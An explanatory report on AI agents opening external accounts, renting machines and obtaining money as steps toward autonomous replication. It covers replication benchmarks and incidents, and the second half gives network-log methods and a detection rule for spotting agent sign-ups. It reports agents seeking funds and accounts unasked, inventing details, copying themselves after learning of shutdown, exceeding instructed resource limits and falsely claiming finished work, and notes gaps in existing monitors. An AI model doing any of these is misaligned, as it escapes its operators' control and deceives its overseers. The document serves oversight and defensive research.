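# New external account registrations as evidence that an AI agent is acquiring independent resources

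## What it means for an AI agent to acquire resources of its own

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Some steps need things that exist only on other companies' systems, such as a mailbox, a server or a domain name. The agent can use one that somebody has lent it, or it can sign up for a new one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security test in which the company's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish a file in a public software registry. The registry required an account, the account required an email address, and an email provider asked for a phone number. Phone numbers often cost money, so the model looked for funds before it backtracked and found a free email provider.

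Each of these requests leaves a record. The records matter because safety researchers worry about AI systems that could keep themselves running outside anyone's control, and such a system would need accounts, money and machines. Whether a new account is evidence of this kind of independence depends first on whose account it is.

### Delegated accounts and independent resources

The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and is answerable for it. An external account is one with a service the operator does not run, such as a domain registrar, a cloud host, an email provider or a code host. A delegated account is an external account that the operator owns and has let the agent use. Early research on agent autonomy depended on delegated accounts. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) found that their agents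 often failed to open accounts with email providers and similar services. So for most tasks they gave the agents working credentials, including those for an Amazon cloud account and, in one task, an email account with a debit card.

An independent resource is an account, machine, name or sum of money that the agent controls and could still use if the operator withdrew its access. One can distinguish it from a delegated account by checking who holds the password, who pays, and whether access would continue after the operator ended the run.

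When a company issues an agent a key to its cloud account, the company holds the password and pays the bill, and cancelling the key ends the agent's access. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) places such an agent at the lowest of four levels. A human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and means of payment, so shutting down the process or revoking the credentials is enough to stop the agent. At the second level, the agent holds money and covers its own costs, meaning that its expected revenue over some period, E[R], is at least C, its spending in that period on model use, tools, hosting, transaction fees and failed attempts (E[R] ≥ C). It still depends on a particular host or an account tied to somebody's identity, so closing that host or account disables the agent regardless of its balance. At the third level, the agent can start new copies on other machines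 faster than anyone takes them down, so ending a single run no longer achieves much. The fourth level adds the ability to rewrite its own code and strategies as conditions change.

An account that outlasts the run may still be of little use to the agent. Suppose an agent on its operator's server opens a free mailbox with a password it made up. The mailbox will remain after the run ends, but the agent will not be there to use it unless a copy is running somewhere else or a later run finds the password. The password is probably also in the transcript, the stored record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, so the operator can read it and take over the mailbox. The mailbox becomes a fully independent resource once something outside the operator's systems can log in to it.

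Many cases fall in between. If an operator tells an agent to open an account in the company's name with the company's card, the account is delegated even though the agent filled in the form. The agent may still enter details the operator didn't expect. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from the CRUX project, which tests agents on real jobs such as publishing an iPhone app. The agent invented a phone number when it could have asked its operators for the right one, and nobody noticed until researchers reviewed the logs.

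One proposal, which *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) calls "Know Your Agent", is to settle these matters before the agent starts. Under this proposal, a firm should know who operates an agent, which wallets and accounts it may use, how much it may spend and how to revoke its authority. An operator with such a list can check a new account against it instead of having to work out afterwards what it had meant to allow.

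### The sign-up chain

Registering for a service usually involves giving a contact address, passing a bot check, and completing a payment or identity check before getting access. The order varies, and free services often skip one or two of these steps.

The contact address is an email address or a phone number. The service sends a verification message to it, and the registrant returns a code or clicks a link to show that they control the address. An agent without an address therefore has to register for one before it can finish the first registration. *RepliBench*, a set of replication tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes a task in which the agent signs up for a cloud account and has to handle simulated email and text-message verification.

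The next step is the bot check, which is meant to separate people from programs. It can be a visible puzzle, known as a CAPTCHA, or a score that the site computes in the background from the visitor's browser and connection. When one of the agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested ran into a CAPTCHA, the human overseer closed the browsing session. The agent tried other approaches but never finished the task.

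The service may then ask for payment, proof of identity, or both. A payment card partly serves as both, since a bank has usually already checked the cardholder's identity. Banks and some cloud and payment companies carry out formal identity checks, known as KYC ("know your customer"), typically by asking for an official document and a matching photograph. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, points out that the KYC rules assume a human account holder. When an agent controls the wallet, it is unclear who the customer is. Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to depend on cryptocurrency because an agent has no legal identity to show a bank, whereas anyone who holds the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it.

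Once registration is complete, the registrant gets a login, or an access key that a program can use directly. The new account often leads to others. A new mailbox becomes the contact address for the next sign-up, and a new cloud account can supply the machine that runs all the later steps.

### Where a registration is visible

The operator's own systems give the fullest view. They can record outgoing network traffic (egress) to a sign-up page, along with the transcript of what the agent typed there and why. They also hold the activity logs of any delegated accounts. For example, according to AWS's *Acquire Infrastructure*, if someone uses an organisation's Amazon cloud credentials to acquire a domain, the action appears in that organisation's CloudTrail log.

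The service provider knows only what the registrant entered, where the connection came from and whether anyone answered the verification message. It does not know what task the registrant was working on, and it may not know that the registrant is an agent. One software engineer whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed thought it "futile" to try to tell agents from people by technical traces, because both increasingly use the same browsers, devices and connections.

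Public records provide the least evidence of new registrations. A new domain appears in registration databases and in the domain name system (the internet's directory of names and addresses), and a new security certificate normally appears in a public log, but a new mailbox leaves no public record.

Bollinger and colleagues sort the traces of AI agents in a similar way. Anybody can check open traces, semi-open ones require access to a platform or network, and closed ones, which are the most informative, require internal access or legal process. They rate outsiders' chance of spotting an agent's unexpected external connections or copies as low, but high if regulators had access to the companies' data. They based these ratings on a literature review and 14 expert interviews, and they describe the framework as exploratory. The paper dates from June 2026, a month before Anthropic disclosed its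 incidents, so it did not draw on those cases.

### Why account creation worries people

The underlying concern is autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains resources, copies itself onto new machines and keeps those copies running without human help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines the copying part strictly, requiring the agent to deploy a complete working replica on other machines without supervision. The replica must include the agent's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), application code and software environment.

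A replica needs a machine to run on, and machines cost money. RepliBench divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy, and keeping the copy running outside human control. Kinniment and colleagues at METR, which tests AI models independently of the companies that build them, drew up a similar list in 2023 that included making money, buying computing power with it, installing the system on new machines, and changing approach when a strategy fails. On both lists, the agent needs a machine before it can make a copy. The usual way to get one is to rent it, which requires an account, an address and a means of payment. The agent would therefore usually register early in the process, while it is still running on its operator's systems. An agent can skip registration by breaking into other people's machines, as models did in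 experiments reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026).

In the threat model, an agent pursuing some goal would do better with resources that its operator cannot take away, so it opens accounts, gets money, rents a machine and installs a copy of itself there. If the operator shuts down the original, the copy keeps running, pays its own bills and makes further copies. This could happen without anyone building in a wish to survive. The AI Security Institute argues that independence from human oversight would be useful for a wide range of goals, and 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* says a model might grab computing power simply because training rewards it for solving the problem in front of it by whatever means it can find. The copies become harder to trace to the company that built the model as the agent moves onto its own infrastructure. People could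 also release a self-replicating agent deliberately, which *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* treats as a separate threat with fewer barriers.

How likely any of this is remains disputed. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes loss of control as uncertain but says many experts take it seriously. Its results from the third quarter of 2025 showed several of the underlying skills improving, though only in controlled and simplified environments. Since then, at least one agent has opened real accounts on the internet. As for motive, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that it had found no sign of its models pursuing goals of their own. Its harsher assessment in September judged the models' conduct to be misaligned but still found no goals beyond the assigned task. An agent can evidently complete several steps of the sign-up chain just because an exercise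 seems to require them.

### The same stage in human attacks

Security analysts had names for this stage before AI agents reached it. The American non-profit research organisation MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. One of its main categories, Resource Development, covers how attackers get what they will need later. Within it, "Acquire Infrastructure" covers buying or renting things such as domains, servers and web services, and "Establish Accounts" covers creating social media, email and cloud accounts. "Compromise Infrastructure" and "Compromise Accounts" cover taking over infrastructure and accounts that belong to someone else.

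MITRE's *Establish Accounts* (2022), the catalogue's entry on cloud accounts, also describes the sign-up chain, noting that an attacker may have to create an email account before registering with a cloud provider. Free trials can supply servers at little or no cost. In one campaign in the catalogue, attackers opened trial accounts with the business software company Salesforce and used them to register malicious applications.

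Defenders rarely catch any of this as it happens. A bank, for example, cannot see a criminal in another country open a mailbox. MITRE's *Establish Accounts* (2020) says that much of the activity takes place where the target organisation cannot see it, and recommends looking for later stages of the attack, such as phishing messages. Servers and domains are somewhat easier to detect. MITRE's *Acquire Infrastructure* (2020) suggests using internet scans and domain registration databases, but a scan can find a server only after the attacker has set it up.

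An agent's operator is much better placed than the bank to notice a registration. The agent's browser normally runs on machines that the operator controls or rents, its requests leave through a network that the operator can log, and the transcript records what the agent typed into the form. The operator may therefore see an attempt to register before the account exists, but only if somebody keeps the logs and reads them. The machines may also belong to a contractor. Anthropic's tests ran in an environment built by an outside company, Irregular, and neither company knew that the environment had a live internet connection. Anthropic found the registration in late July, when it searched 141,006 past test runs. The earliest incidents it found dated from April.

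## The acquisition steps that autonomous replication tests measure

Three years before Anthropic found a real account registration in its test records, researchers started testing whether agents could get accounts, money and machines. The tests score each step of autonomous replication separately, so they show which steps agents can complete and which tend to stop them. Many of these steps would also leave a trace if an agent tried them outside a test.

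### Early tests at METR and Google DeepMind

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals (now METR) built four simple agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. They gave all four the same 12 tasks. A person watched every run and approved each action in the web browser.

Five of the 12 tasks required an outside company's service, and the researchers supplied the access. One was a phone call through Twilio, a company that lets programs make calls and send texts. Two involved a server on Amazon's cloud, one used OpenAI's programming interface, and the fifth was a phishing attack on a volunteer. Another task, creating a Bitcoin wallet, required no account because anyone can generate a wallet on their own machine.

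The agents completed 9 of the 48 runs. All four agents found a password in a file, three runs ended with the right answer from a website, and two agents made the phone call. No agent finished a task on Amazon's cloud, although one started a large server there and got partway through installing a language model. One agent created a Bitcoin wallet but got stuck working out how to reach its credentials.

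The phishing task is the most relevant to registrations. The agent needed to put a fake login page online but had no hosting account. It found several hosting companies and tried to sign up with two. It entered "aiassistant@example.com" instead of the working email address on its server. That domain is reserved for documentation, so no verification message could have reached the agent. A security check stopped it at the first company, and on the second company's site it repeatedly clicked the wrong element. Both registrations failed, but an operator watching the network would still have seen the agent visit two sign-up pages, and the first company would have had a filled-in form with an email address that couldn't receive mail.

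Google DeepMind called the same abilities "self-proliferation" and wrote ten tasks to measure them. *GDM Dangerous Capabilities*, which documents a public version of these tasks, lists setting up email, installing a language model, installing a web-browsing agent and setting up a Bitcoin wallet. Other tasks on the list, such as tracking an employee or winning a celebrity endorsement, have less to do with accounts.

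According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's technical report on a family of open models, DeepMind's evaluators give partial credit by counting the milestones an agent reaches within each task. They also measure how many bits of expert help the agent would need to finish. One bit is the information in a single yes-or-no choice, so an expert who picks the best of eight suggested actions supplies at most three bits. The largest Gemma 2 model reached more milestones than Google's earlier Gemini 1.0 Ultra but could not complete the easiest full task, installing the Bitcoin wallet. The milestones are more useful than the final result to anyone watching for registrations, because an agent can reach a sign-up page, and be noticed there, without getting an account.

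OpenAI ran similar tests. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compares them with METR's and DeepMind's. For the step where the model gets a machine, METR used Amazon's cloud, DeepMind used Google's, and OpenAI used a Bitcoin wallet and a container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate computer. Between April 2024 and February 2025, DeepMind and OpenAI reported that their models could do only a few of the steps.

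### RepliBench

The AI Security Institute's RepliBench, published in 2025, covers acquisition in much more detail. The institute adapted fault tree analysis, a safety engineering method that works backwards from an unwanted event through everything that would have to happen first. Here the event was an AI system replicating across the internet. The researchers divided the abilities this would take until each was small enough to test. The result was 20 task families, many with easier and harder variants, across four domains.

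The resource tasks follow the sign-up chain fairly closely. In AWS Signup, the agent registers for a cloud account with simulated verification messages. In other tasks, it must navigate a computing provider's website and rent a machine of a suitable size, create a Bitcoin wallet and send a transaction, or try to persuade simulated people to pay it. In Pass KYC Check, it submits a selfie and a photograph of a made-up identity document, and succeeds if a simple identity-checking system accepts them.

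RepliBench reports its results as pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)^10.

A pass@10 score of 50% therefore requires a success rate of only about 0.067 per attempt, or roughly fourteen failures for every success. Pass@10 is a sensible way to measure a dangerous ability because an agent at large could keep trying. But an agent that "can open an account" by this measure may leave many failed sign-ups behind.

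The best model in the study was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. According to the AI Security Institute's conference paper, it scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest variants of 9.

The AI Security Institute's publications give different sizes for the study. The conference paper reports 86 tasks and five models, while the blog post reports seven models and gives the number of tasks as both 65 and 86. The correct number of tasks is probably 86, since it appears in both the paper and the blog post's description of the fault tree. TakeOverBench, a website that tracks scores on tests of this kind, also lists seven models and cites the RepliBench paper as its source. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores highest at 68%, and the two oldest models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, score lowest at 28% and 13%. The paper's count most likely leaves out those two, because the blog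 post also charts results for the "five most performant" models.

Models did best on tasks with well-defined interfaces. They navigated computing providers' websites, chose machines of the right size and handled cryptocurrency transactions. They also had some success persuading simulated people to send money. No model passed the identity check. The AI Security Institute concluded that an agent would face serious barriers to using banks unless a person helped it. It also expected this result to become outdated, because better image generators came out soon after the tests.

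The identity check (KYC) result is better evidence about an agent's access to banks and card companies than about its access to servers, because an agent may not need a bank to rent servers. Qu and colleagues describe an agent that saves cryptocurrency until it exceeds a "replication budget" and then spends it directly on cloud machines and model use. Such an agent never has to pass the check that every RepliBench model failed, and it relies on cryptocurrency, which those models handled well. It does have to find companies that will sell it computing power for cryptocurrency without checking its identity.

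An agent that can pass each component task may still fail to complete the whole sequence. If it has to clear four steps and has an independent 50% chance of clearing each one within ten attempts, it will get through all four about one time in sixteen. The AI Security Institute argues that a model which cannot do all of the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but it does not claim the reverse. Its argument also holds only for the routes it had in mind, since an agent that fails every sign-up task might still get a machine by hacking.

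### Later scores and the developers' policies

The AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks results on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models were above 60%. In the third quarter of 2025, the five highest-scoring models were strongest at getting computing power and money, and weaker at installing copies and keeping them running. If that ordering carries over to real conditions, operators should expect to see agents that can obtain resources before they see agents that can use them to install and maintain copies of themselves.

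Public scores are out of date. TakeOverBench shows no new RepliBench entry for 13 months, and the newest model with a RepliBench score there is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the older failures are weak evidence of what a model released in late 2026 can do.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes how Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight in deciding what to release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's safeguards to its abilities, originally listed autonomous replication as a trigger for the stricter ASL-3 tier. The 2024 version made it a checkpoint that did not require ASL-3, and the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from the "tracked" to the "research" category of its Preparedness Framework, so a high score no longer delays a release.

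Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists four risk domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine learning research; and harmful manipulation. The framework also includes an exploratory approach to misalignment, but has no separate domain for self-proliferation.

The companies may still be testing, since a developer can run a test without making releases depend on it, but they now have less reason to publish the results. The AI Security Institute was still running RepliBench in the third quarter of 2025. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the non-profit Palisade Research have published newer replication experiments, but in both the agent could copy itself without signing up for anything.

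### Copying without an account

Several of the most widely reported replication results come from experiments of this kind. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University told agents to create a running copy of themselves in a new container. They tested 32 models whose weights anyone can download, because a copy of an agent built on a closed model would still depend on the developer's servers. Each model had ten trials. A trial succeeded if the copied model and its agent program were both running in the new container and answered a greeting.

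Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once, and two of them succeeded in 70% of trials. Success had a correlation of about 0.69 with scores on LiveBench, a benchmark of general ability.

Pan and colleagues contrast this with the more reassuring results from OpenAI and DeepMind. They suspect the companies' tests did not draw out what the models could do, but they could not confirm this because the companies published too little about their set-ups.

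The Fudan experiment includes a step called "resource acquisition", for which the prompt gives the agent the address of a local authentication server, a client ID of six zeros and a secret of six nines. The agent asks the server for an access token and uses the token to request a container. The researchers registered the client themselves and modelled the procedure on Google's cloud. The agent does not have to open a mailbox, pay a bill or prove its identity. An agent that copied itself this way outside a test would be using a delegated account, and the evidence would be in the account owner's logs.

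*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025) placed agents on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that run and manage many copies of a program. In one scenario, the agent had to keep a service responding quickly as demand rose. Nobody told it to replicate, but it could relieve the load by starting more copies of itself.

The researchers measured whether an agent made more copies than the job required. Their Overuse Rate is

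OR = (number of trials in which n > N) / T,

where n is the number of copies the agent made in a trial, N is the number it needed, and T is the number of trials.

Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in all ten trials. The Qwen model made too many copies every time, 66 in total. Claude Sonnet 4 made 20, and never more than the task needed. A test that recorded only whether each model could replicate would have given them the same score.

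In a variation on the scenario, Zhang and colleagues forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources while still asking them to fix the overload. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating entirely, and OpenAI's o4-mini dropped from replicating in 90% of trials to 20%. Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in every trial, even though it had been conservative about how many copies it made. The instructions conflicted on purpose, so the agent had to neglect one of them, and each model had only ten trials.

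"Uncontrolled replication" may be too strong a term for what happened on the cluster. An engineer who starts six copies of a service when two are enough has wasted money, and the operator can delete the extra copies with one command. None of the copies was independent in the way a new external account could be.

*SOCK* (2025) stays similarly close to the machine. It scores models on five tasks involving ordinary command-line tools and running processes.

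### What a real attempt would leave behind

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) proposes a way to check each new resource before an agent can use it. It cites RepliBench as a reason to treat resource acquisition as an observable security event. The table applies that idea to the test steps, and its fourth column lists the traces one would expect if an agent tried each step on a live service.

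| Test step | Tested by | Account it implies | Trace of a real attempt | Service in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign up with a web host | Kinniment and colleagues | Hosting account and a mailbox | Visit to a sign-up page, submitted form, verification email | Real hosts; a person approved each browser action |
| Make a phone call from a program | Kinniment and colleagues | Twilio account | Call record and charge on the account | Real; researchers supplied the account |
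| Start a server on Amazon's cloud | Kinniment and colleagues | Amazon cloud account | Entry in the account's activity log, and a charge | Real; researchers supplied the account |
| Set up a language model on a cloud server | Google DeepMind | Google cloud account | Entry in the account's activity log, and a charge | Real, according to Pan and colleagues |
| Create a Bitcoin wallet | Kinniment and colleagues; AI Security Institute | None | Wallet software on the machine; a public ledger entry once money moves | Real software in 2023; RepliBench simulated outside services where possible |
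| Open a cloud account | AI Security Institute | Amazon cloud account, mailbox and phone number | Visit to a sign-up page, verification email and text, payment attempt | Simulated email and text verification |
| Rent a machine through a provider's website | AI Security Institute | Cloud account with a means of payment | Payment, and the provider's record of a new machine | Simulated where possible |
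| Persuade people to send money | AI Security Institute | Messaging account, plus a wallet or payment account | Outgoing messages and an incoming payment | Simulated people |
| Pass an identity check | AI Security Institute | Bank or payment account | Submitted images and a decision, held by the checking company | Simple simulated check |
| Obtain a container with a supplied login | Pan and colleagues | None beyond the supplied login | Token request to the authentication server | Local imitation of a cloud login |
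| Add copies on a cluster | Zhang and colleagues | None beyond the operator's own | Scaling command and new copies in the cluster's logs | Cluster that the researchers ran |

Most of these traces appear even if the attempt fails. A rejected form, an unanswered verification email and a declined card all show that somebody tried to register. The main exception is the wallet, which an agent can create without contacting any company, and nothing about it becomes public until money moves. If the researchers supplied an account, the equivalent trace in real life would reach the account's owner and might look like ordinary use.

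### Ability under instruction

The agents in the METR and RepliBench tests were following instructions. As well as a task, Kinniment and colleagues gave their GPT-4 agents a standing prompt with the ultimate goal of gaining and keeping control of as many resources as possible. They prompted their Claude agent to gain resources and survive as long as it could. When an agent refused a step, an overseer rewrote the refusal as agreement and let the run continue. One agent stated that, as a language model, it was unable to sign up for a Twilio account. The researchers' guidance was to delete such a statement or replace it with one saying that it could. They did this openly, to find out what the agents could do with their reluctance removed. A sign-up completed under those conditions therefore gives an operator almost no evidence about whether an agent would open an account that nobody had asked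 for.

Reluctance can also push scores below a model's real ability. The AI Security Institute saw models skip parts of a task that seemed ethically dubious, claim to have finished without doing anything, stop early, or refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* also notes that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate in practice or that it would try to do so spontaneously.

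There is some evidence about whether agents are inclined to copy themselves. Besides the cluster experiments, Pan and colleagues found cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down and copied itself without being told to. In a 2024 experiment by Meinke and colleagues, which *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites, models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. These agents already had access to somewhere they could put a copy. The experiments did not test whether the same pressures would lead an agent to register an account.

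### Simulated services and real ones

A simulated sign-up page mostly tests whether an agent can fill in forms and return a code. A real company can reject a correctly completed registration because it distrusts the connection or the card. It can also keep a record of earlier attempts. Researchers usually reset a test environment between attempts, so the tenth attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. On a live site, nine failures may make the tenth attempt less likely to succeed, which would violate the pass@10 formula's assumption that attempts are independent. A RepliBench score therefore probably overstates an agent's chances with any one real provider.

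The real internet can also be easier than a test. An agent in AWS Signup fails if it cannot sign up with one company, but an agent online can try another, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it needed an email address. The online agent only needs to sign up for the least demanding service that meets its needs, and a simulation of a single large provider does not measure whether it can.

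## Sign-up traffic in the operator's network logs

Outside a test, the operator has to search whatever records it keeps for an agent's attempts to register accounts. Many organisations already log their network traffic, and a registration normally has to cross that network. Nearly all web traffic is now encrypted, though, so what an operator can learn depends on the kind of log it keeps.

### Name lookups, connections and decrypted requests

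Before a program can contact a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). A DNS log records these lookups. The *dns.log* page in the manual for Zeek, a free network-monitoring program, shows typical entries, which contain the time, the machine that made the request, the name it looked up and the addresses returned.

Chiao and Gibbs, who work for a company that sells domain data, call this lookup the earliest observable signal of what an agent is considering. They have a point about timing, since an operator can usually stop the visit by refusing to answer the lookup. But an agent that looks up a registrar may only be comparing prices.

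A connection log records which machine contacted which, when, for how long, and how many bytes went each way. It can often include the site's name as well. Web traffic normally uses an encryption protocol called TLS, but the browser's opening message usually carries the site's name unencrypted, because one server may host many sites. In an example from Zeek's *ssl.log*, a program fetched a single home page. The logs show that it connected to www.taosecurity.com, sent 831 bytes, received 34,650 and took 0.13 seconds, but they do not show which page it requested.

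Zeek can also add a fingerprint, called JA3, of the program that made the connection. This might help distinguish an agent's browser from its scripts, but it isn't very dependable. In the manual's example, the same program produced a different fingerprint on the third site it visited, and the author could not explain why.

The operator needs a decrypting proxy to see the requests themselves. The proxy receives the agent's traffic, decrypts and logs it, and opens its own encrypted connection to the site. For this to work, the agent's machine must trust a certificate that the operator installs. Decrypted traffic yields the fields that Zeek's *http.log* describes, including the method (GET fetches a page and POST submits data), the host, the path, the size of the request and the status code of the reply. A log format in Broadcom's *Enable logging of HTTPS URL*, written for a commercial proxy,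 adds the page the visitor came from and the username used to log in to the proxy. If the operator gives each agent its own proxy login, the username shows which agent made a request.

A proxy that passes traffic through without decrypting it records little more than a connection log does. Uhlar (2025) suggested in a Squid user discussion, *HTTPS Requests in a Transparent Proxy without SSL Bump*, that such a proxy could at least log the server name if the browser sends it. According to Squid's *SslBump Peek and Splice*, the proxy writes that entry only when the connection closes. The agent may have finished registering by then.

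### One registration, step by step

The table shows what each kind of log would normally record if an agent used a browser to open an account with a domain registrar.

| Step | Name-lookup log | Connection log | Decrypting proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | Registrar's name, the machine that asked, the answer | Short exchange with the lookup server | Nothing |
| Encrypted connection | Nothing | Both addresses, the time, the server name | The connection and the site's certificate |
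| Page load | Names of other sites the page draws on | Bytes received | GET /signup, status 200 |
| Bot check | Bot-check provider's name | Connection to the provider | Requests to the provider and their sizes |
| Form submission | Nothing | More bytes sent | POST /signup, size of the form, status |
| Redirect to a confirmation page | Nothing | More bytes received | Status 302, then GET /verify-email |
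| First authenticated request | Possibly a new name, if customers use a separate host | Possibly a new connection | GET /account/domains |

The name-lookup and connection logs may be sparser than this. A machine stores the answer to a lookup for a while (60 seconds in Zeek's example), so several visits in quick succession may leave only one entry in the name-lookup log. Browsers also reuse connections, so the page load, form submission and redirect can appear as a single line in the connection log, with one byte total.

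The browser has to contact a specialist company to run a bot check, so a lookup of that company's name shows that the agent met a check somewhere. The check may not have been on a sign-up page, because websites also use them on login pages, contact forms and comment boxes. The proxy log can show which page led to the check.

Even a decrypting proxy does not usually log what the agent typed. The standard Zeek log records the size of the form but not its contents, so the operator would have to find the name and email address in the transcript. Some proxies can store the contents too, but then the log will also contain any passwords the agent submitted.

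The status code helps show whether the site accepted the form. A 302 sends the browser to another page, often one that asks the registrant to check their email. Many newer sites submit the form through a script and reply with 201 ("created"). A site that rejects a form may show it again with a 200, so a submission doesn't prove that an account was created.

An agent that opens an account with a registrar and one that only reads the registrar's price list look up the same domain name, and their connections carry the same server name. In the connection log, only size and duration can distinguish the two cases. In Zeek's examples, fetching one page meant sending between 800 and 1,000 bytes. A sign-up form might add a kilobyte or two, but so might a login, a search or a script that reports mouse movements. Only the decrypting proxy records that the agent sent a POST request to /signup.

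Companies that put registration on a separate host, such as signup.provider.example, are an exception. For them, a DNS lookup or server name alone is good evidence that the agent reached the sign-up page, though not that it submitted the form.

### A rule for finding registrations

An agent's operator has to write its own rule to search for new accounts, because published guidance does not provide one. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Cloud Accounts* (2025) and *Detection of Email Accounts* (2025) only suggest looking for later stages of an attack.

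The rule below reads a decrypting proxy's log. It uses a list of services where an agent might open accounts, a list of common sign-up page paths, and a baseline of the requests the task normally needs.

```
SERVICE_HOSTS = hosts of registrars, DNS providers, cloud providers,
                email providers, payment companies, tunnel services
SIGNUP_PATHS  = /signup, /sign-up, /register, /join, /users/new
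CONFIRM_PATHS = /verify, /confirm, /welcome, /check-your-email
BASELINE      = for each task, the expected (host, method, path)

for each request r in the proxy log, oldest first:

    if r matches BASELINE[r.task]:
        skip to the next request

    kind   = category of r.host in SERVICE_HOSTS, or none
    signup = r.path contains an entry in SIGNUP_PATHS
    submit = r.method is POST or PUT

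    if signup and submit and kind is not none:
        alert HIGH, "registration submitted", kind
    else if signup and submit:
        alert MEDIUM, "registration with unlisted service"
    else if signup and kind is not none:
        alert LOW, "sign-up page opened"
    else if kind is tunnel:
        alert MEDIUM, "tunnel service contacted"
    else if r.host is new to both this task and this run:
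        note "new destination"

    if r.path contains an entry in CONFIRM_PATHS
       and this agent has an open submission alert for r.host:
        mark that alert "probably accepted"
```

A tunnel is a relay service that makes a program on a private machine reachable from the public internet. The rule raises an alert on any unexpected contact with a tunnel service, because a program may start a tunnel without visiting a sign-up page.

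In the invented log below, a company has told an agent to update its documentation site. The baseline allows the agent to download packages from packages.example, read the company's files on code.example, and submit changes to those files.

| Line | Time | Host | Request | Bytes submitted | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | packages.example | GET /simple/docs-theme | 0 | 200 | In baseline, skipped |
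| 2 | 10:04:37 | registrar.example | GET /pricing | 0 | 200 | Note: new destination |
| 3 | 10:05:02 | registrar.example | GET /signup | 0 | 200 | LOW: sign-up page opened |
| 4 | 10:05:04 | botcheck.example | POST /challenge | 2,310 | 200 | Note: new destination |
| 5 | 10:05:41 | registrar.example | POST /signup | 1,648 | 302 | HIGH: registration submitted, registrar |
| 6 | 10:05:42 | registrar.example | GET /verify-email | 0 | 200 | Line 5 marked "probably accepted" |
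| 7 | 10:09:15 | registrar.example | GET /account/domains | 0 | 200 | No alert |
| 8 | 10:12:30 | code.example | POST /docs/pulls | 2,204 | 201 | In baseline, skipped |
| 9 | 10:13:08 | code.example | POST /signup | 702 | 422 | MEDIUM: registration with unlisted service |
| 10 | 10:16:50 | news.example | POST /newsletter/signup | 61 | 200 | MEDIUM: registration with unlisted service |

The registrar account is the clear case because the agent opened the sign-up form, submitted it, reached a page about email verification and, three and a half minutes later, loaded a page that only a customer should be able to see. If the agent had only read the prices, the rule would have recorded a note without raising an alert.

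On line 9, the agent tried to open a second account on the code host, and the site rejected the details with a 422. The rule catches this attempt only because the baseline approves particular requests to code.example rather than everything on the site. Line 10 is a false alarm caused by the agent subscribing to a newsletter. An operator could exclude newsletter paths or accept a few alerts like this one.

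A connection log of the same 15 minutes would probably show one or two connections to registrar.example and an ordinary connection to code.example. It would not show the attempt on line 9.

### What counts as normal traffic

Detection depends heavily on the baseline of normal traffic, which is also the easiest part to get wrong. *GenAI Process Connection to Unusual Domain* (2025), a rule from the security-monitoring software company Elastic, uses the previous seven days as its baseline. It raises an alert when an AI tool such as Claude, Codex or Cursor, running on an Apple computer, contacts a domain that has not appeared in that period. Elastic wrote the rule mainly to catch attackers who have hijacked a tool, but an agent visiting an unfamiliar email provider could also trigger it.

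To limit alerts, the rule exempts a long list of domains, including GitHub, most of Google's and Amazon's cloud hosts, Cloudflare, the payment company Stripe, the main registries for Python and JavaScript packages, and the host of Google's reCAPTCHA bot check. These exemptions are sensible for an office of programmers, whose tools contact such sites all day, but they also cover many of the places where an agent would go to get an account, a server or a means of payment.

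The rule also matches only connections opened by programs whose names are on its list, which does not include web browsers or curl, a common command-line program for fetching web pages. It would therefore miss an agent that registers by driving Chrome, because Chrome opens the connection. Elastic's *Uncommon DNS Request via Bun or Node.js* adds some coverage by watching DNS lookups from those two programs, which run JavaScript outside a browser, but it would not cover Chrome either.

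Another approach is to use statistics to learn which traffic is normal. Elastic's *Unusual Network Destination Domain Name* uses machine learning to find rarely visited domains, and warns that an occasional visit to a technical support page or a vendor's site may trigger it. Agents doing research make such visits constantly. A learned baseline can also include the behaviour it is meant to catch. If agents have been opening free mailboxes unnoticed for months, the email provider will look normal.

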